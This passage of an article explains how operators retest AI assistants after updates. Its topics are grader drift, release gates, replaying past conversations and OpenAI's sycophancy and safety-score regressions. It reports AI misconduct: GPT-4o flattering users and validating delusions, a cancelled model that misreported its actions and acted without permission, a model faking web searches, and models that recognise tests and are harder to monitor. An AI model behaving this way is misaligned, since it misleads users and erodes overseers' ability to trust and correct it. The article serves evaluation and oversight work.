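In the second row, failures seem to have doubled, although the assistant is the same. In the third row, failures have more than doubled, but the reported rate has hardly changed.

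Real upgrades can change a grader in either direction. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen became more lenient between versions 3.5 and 3.6. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of its top-30% selection differed from the previous version's. It still wrote comments specific to each proposal, so someone who read only the comments would have thought it was working. On code reviews, the same version still distinguished good work from bad.

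Zhang and Yang recommend adjusting the new grader's scores if it is uniformly stricter or more lenient, grading the old answers again if it ranks answers differently, and not using it if it gives nearly everything the same score. They could tell these cases apart with about 200 grading calls on a fixed set of examples, though they settled the exact thresholds after seeing some of their data. The examples have to come from the team's own task, since a check on code reviews would have missed Mistral's failure on proposals.

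*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses a similar set to monitor a grader. People label a fixed collection of answers once, and the current grader rescores them at regular intervals. Because the answers stay the same, any change in their scores must come from the grader. When Li replaced one Gemini model with another as the grader, this method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the assistant. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test after every new result, raised false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed, because each repetition adds another chance of a false positive.

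For the news site, the fixed set could contain 200 saved answers about Farrant, including difficult ones such as "Farrant denied any part in the fraud." If the engineers also save every answer from earlier tests, a new grader can mark both the old and new answers, which keeps the comparison fair.

Using the same grader for both versions removes much of the problem when comparing them, but not when estimating the absolute failure rate. When Kaplan compared versions of a model with a single grader, the grader accounted for only 2–16% of the noise. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured how much a safety score depended on which of three models did the grading. Overall differences between the graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements over particular answers for another 16.7%. In his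 tests on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones.

Adding test questions would not correct this, because a lenient grader is lenient on all of them. Messing projects that three graders and three wordings of the grading prompt would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. A larger design, at 120 times the cost, would reduce it by only another 5%.

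## When should the tests be run again, and what do they miss?

A stored test protects a fix only if someone runs it after the assistant changes and can stop the change when the assistant fails the test. So the news site's engineers have to make their 200 cases about Odile Farrant part of how they handle complaints and release new versions.

### From a complaint to a closed case

When Farrant complains, the engineers could take these steps:

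1. Save the question, the conversation before it, the surface, the prompt and the model version. Ask the question repeatedly until the accusation appears.
2. Switch off any filter and then retrieval, to find out which layer produces the accusation.
3. Block the accusation with a filter on every surface, and record why the filter exists and who will review it.
4. Look for the cause and correct it, for example by deleting the blog post from the index.
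5. Add the question and its variants to the stored tests.
6. Run all the tests, then release the correction to a few readers.
7. Compare those readers' complaints and a sample of their answers with everyone else's before releasing it to all.
8. Repeat the tests with the temporary filter off, and remove it only if the accusation stays away.

The limited release in step 6 produces few answers about Farrant. If readers ask about her twenty times a month and 5% of them get the new version, the engineers can expect one relevant answer a month. The release is better for finding damage to ordinary answers. For high-risk uses, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* also suggests a shadow deployment, in which the new version answers live questions in the background and nobody acts on its answers. The engineers could then check all twenty answers without exposing readers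 to them.

Anthropic's experience shows why step 8 needs care. In December 2024, the company found that Claude occasionally dropped the most likely next word when running on one type of chip, and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code to fix what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. A shortcut for finding the most likely words could pick entirely the wrong ones, depending on the size of the batch and on how the model was set up. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A test without the temporary fix therefore has to run each prompt many times under the conditions of live traffic.

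### Which changes call for a rerun?

The risk-based framework lists four occasions for retesting: a new model, a new prompt, a new search ranking, or a major update to the documents. This list is too narrow for the news site, because a single re-crawled page could bring the accusation back. It also omits several changes that have caused trouble in practice.

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model's weights.

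| Change | Dates live | Effect | Why Anthropic released it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Users found it less intelligent | Tests showed a slight loss of quality, which Anthropic accepted for the sake of speed |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | A bug cleared it at every turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive | The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and passed code reviews and automated tests |
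| Prompt line limiting the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one test | Several weeks of testing had used a narrower set of tests |

Anthropic found the effect of the prompt line by removing lines one at a time and running a broader set of tests. It now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes the Claude Code prompt. For changes that might make the model less capable, it also promised gradual releases and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before it reaches more users.

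An assistant's answers can change without anyone editing the assistant. From 5 August 2025, Anthropic's systems sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread traffic between servers made this more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests. If an operator had sent 200 test questions a day, one or two would have reached the wrong servers at the 0.8% rate, and about 32 at the 16% rate. The operator might still have noticed nothing. Anthropic says its own evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The routing was also "sticky", meaning follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so tests from a single account could have missed the wrong servers entirely.

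Anthropic decided to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. A smaller operator could use a schedule like this:

| Event | What to run |
|---|---|
| The team edits a prompt line, filter, setting or surrounding code | All cases, on every surface that the change reaches |
| The team refreshes the index or changes the ranking | The cases about Farrant, with the filter off so that it can't hide a returned document |
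| The team installs a new or compressed model | All cases, on the full system and then one layer at a time |
| The team launches a new surface | All cases on that surface |
| Nobody has reported a change | A small set every night, on the live assistant |

### Contracts and gates

The team also has to decide in advance what result will stop a release. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose that each operator write "production contracts", which are measurable rules for how the model must behave. The operator scores its tests separately for each type of risk, so that gains in one can't hide losses in another. A "compatibility gate" then compares the scores with the contract and sends any violation to a review before the update goes live. In their example of a programming assistant, more than 95% of the database code must pass its tests, every structured output must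 have the right format, and no code may break a security rule.

To test this, the researchers wrote 25 programming prompts and ran them by hand on seven Claude models, three to five times each. Code for databases and logins stayed stable from model to model, but the format of structured data often changed. For example, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security-related test the next. The researchers take this as a sign that the provider made an unannounced change.

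Chance is at least as good an explanation for that failure. Code that fails a fifth of the time still passes three to five tests in a row between a third and a half of the time. The researchers also used Claude's web interface, so they did not control the system prompt or have exact version numbers. They report no overall scores to compare with the group results. The trial shows that different kinds of output can change by different amounts, which is a reason to score them separately, but no gate stopped a real update, so it doesn't show that gates prevent failures.

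Chishti and colleagues say they chose their thresholds by intuition, and thresholds are hard to set well. Suppose the news site requires 95% of its 70 neighbouring questions to pass, which means at least 67. An assistant that passes exactly 95% of such questions in the long run would fail this gate almost half the time. A failed gate should therefore lead to more testing and a human decision, and only the worst faults, such as a confirmed accusation, should trigger automatic rejection.

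### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Several checks failed to stop OpenAI from releasing a bad update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them to please them. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Later that week, it gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

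| Check before release | Result | Why it didn't stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Stored tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | None of the release tests tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | No failure reported | They mostly covered harm by malicious users, and results on false statements and deception mainly served to track progress |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | The measurements had too little detail to reveal sycophancy |
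| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said that the model "felt" slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions |

The user trial was a particularly poor check on this update because OpenAI's trials count thumbs-up ratings among their measures of success, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn them. A model trained this way will do well in such a trial even if its advice is bad.

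According to OpenAI, its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, although some worried about tone and style. Employees later described a clearer warning to the New York Times (its investigation appears in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users "with over-the-top language", and three employees said the team had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true only if that discussion stayed outside the formal testing. In both, people noticed something the tests had missed, but their concerns did not stop the release.

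The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from feedback and its own monitoring that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. But a rollback also brings back the old model's problems. This one restored the March version, which was also sycophantic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*.

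OpenAI promised to add sycophancy to its release tests. It also said it would treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the user trials looked good. It promised to let volunteers try releases early and to announce even subtle updates.

### Did the repair last?

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic instead of relying on the prompt. It scored the model's answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. On a stored test where lower is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model 0.052, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests. Some of this gain may come from training on conversations much like those in the test. In early trials with real users, which are better evidence,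 sycophantic answers were 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

OpenAI soon had a chance to use its new test, when users found GPT-5 too formal and the company made it warmer, with touches such as "Good question". OpenAI announced that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. One developer complained in a forum thread, *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, that "Great question!" was now appearing in responses where it hadn't before. The complaint and the test result can both be right, because an answer can open politely without the rest of it being flattery. In October, OpenAI also added tests for emotional reliance, a related problem in which users become too attached to the assistant (OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*).

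There is less published evidence on sycophancy after that. The system cards for GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.5 and the August 2026 update of GPT-5.6 have no section on it, though they report on emotional reliance. Silberling (2026) reported in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when the company removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026. This suggests that its successors scored lower, but doesn't show whether they improved from one to the next.

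Gubailovsky's article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, in the Russian magazine TechInsider, describes a Stanford study that followed weaknesses in language models in general. Nearly half of them disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three grew, including the tendency to agree with the user. OpenAI's large improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 can be real and still not represent the longer trend.

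### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in April 2025. Replaying past conversations can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. Graders then measure the share of replies that show each of 20 known kinds, and the researchers use that share to forecast how often the new model will show it. After release, they measure live conversations in the same way to check the forecast.

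*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) compared forecasts from replay with those from OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the frequency of a fault changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. Replay's estimates of frequency were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

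For GPT-5.4, a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each fault would stay as common as before, did nearly as well as replay. It was more accurate for 9 of the 20 faults, and replay was no better overall. Replay was more accurate for 8 of the 11 faults where something had changed, which are the cases that matter most when deciding on a release.

The largest error was for a fault OpenAI already knew about. GPT-5.1 had sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. A team that relied on the prediction would have thought the fault was nearly gone. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the replay system and the live one, and expect better engineering to reduce it.

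Replay also can't be expected to measure faults that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The news site has the same problem on a smaller scale, since a month of its conversations contains only twenty questions about Farrant. Those conversations also include the old assistant's replies, so if it has already said that she was a witness, the new one may repeat it. The site therefore needs stored tests for the accusation, and replay to look for faults that nobody has reported.

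Sessions in which an assistant takes actions are harder to replay, because a new model with real tools could send an email or delete a file. For its programming agent, OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a model that compared real and imitated sessions mistook the imitation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when the imitating model had access to the original session, the matching code and records of past tool responses.

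### When safety scores fall

OpenAI's system cards show that safety scores can fall from one version to the next. Each score below is the share of replies that did not break OpenAI's rules on a deliberately difficult test.

| Update | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant to GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | Sexual content | 0.926 | 0.866 |
| | Self-harm | 0.923 | 0.895 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Self-harm, long simulated conversations | 0.977 | 0.937 |
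| GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Self-harm, long simulated conversations | 0.967 | 0.901 |
| | Sexual content | 0.970 | 0.914 |
| | Gore | 0.827 | 0.765 |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) shows that an update in June raised the self-harm score from 0.852 to 0.967, but the next model, in August, lost more than half of that gain. The share of replies that broke the rules tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%, and OpenAI calls the fall in the score statistically significant.

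OpenAI released the model anyway, noting that it had seen no increase in bad responses about self-harm in trials with real users. It had given the same reason in March, in its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), and promised to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. It repeated that promise in the August card. The difference could mean that the difficult conversations rarely happen in practice, or that the trials were too small to detect failures in the rare conversations the test is meant to cover. For sexual content, OpenAI relied on additional safeguards outside the model, so that repair again depends on a filter.

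A score can also fall because of the test itself. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hateful content, down from 0.943, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) attributes the fall to requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's rules allow. Scores for the same model can also differ between cards. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.911 for self-harm in simulated conversations in the March card and 0.816 in the August one. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test questions change over time, so readers can compare scores within one card but generally not across cards.

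According to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI cancelled the model in September 2026, a month before its planned release, because its results on deception and on seeking authorization had worsened. It was sometimes dishonest about what it had done, and sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. In April 2025, OpenAI had used its deception tests mainly to track progress. The cancellation suggests that the company now acts on at least some of the behavioural problems it promised to take seriously.

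### What standing tests miss

A fixed set of tests becomes less useful for measuring progress once models pass nearly all of it. By August 2025, OpenAI's recent models passed its standard test for disallowed content almost perfectly, so the company wrote a harder one and planned to stop publishing results from the old one. Models are supposed to pass a regression test every time, and the test remains useful because a later version can bring back a fault that several versions in a row have avoided. The news site should therefore keep its old cases about Farrant, perhaps running some of them less often.

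New test cases can come from real failures. The risk-based framework recommends turning successful attacks on the assistant into stored tests. OpenAI reuses conversations in which users reported factual errors, and the measured improvement depends on whether it counts claims or answers. Individual claims by GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per answer. OpenAI also has models look for past conversations in which the user's mood worsened and judge whether ChatGPT's behaviour might have caused it. This could have helped find a fault that wasn't being measured, but would probably have helped less with sycophancy, since flattered users tend to be pleased.

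Time is a smaller obstacle to rerunning tests than it used to be. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a company that tests its customer-service agents on simulated customers before release. A batch of 100 conversations took less than ten minutes, and the tests caught changes in behaviour, failed tool calls and a server set up without the part that reads those calls. Most of the engineering work went into connecting the simulation to the company's systems, and it needed regular upkeep. The simulation used invented responses for tools that change data, so the tests could not show whether the real tools worked.

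Teams may also train the model to pass the specific tests, deliberately or not. Keeping some test cases hidden reduces this risk, as does replaying conversations that took place after the model's training ended. Neither helps if the team measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI did when it measured user approval.

Models can often recognise a test, and may behave better when they do. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of traditional test conversations as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The news site can therefore make its tests less obvious by using readers' own wording and sending the questions through the normal chat window.

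A model may recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. To check whether its behaviour changes, researchers often read the model's written reasoning, but this may become less useful. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that awareness of being tested limits what its evaluations can show.

Outsiders have the least information, because a provider can change its servers, prompts or filters without telling anyone, but they can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. In 63.9% of comparisons, the replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more. Their estimates of misbehavior were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is useful for a rough comparison,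 but OpenAI points out that people who volunteer their chats may leave out sensitive ones.

An operator can notice an unannounced change by asking the same questions every night and saving the answers with the time and the model's name. The operator usually can't tell what caused the change. Even Anthropic, with full access to its own systems, could not at first reproduce the Claude Code faults that users reported. But if the assistant starts accusing Farrant again one night, the news site's engineers can switch her filter back on in the morning without knowing what the provider changed.
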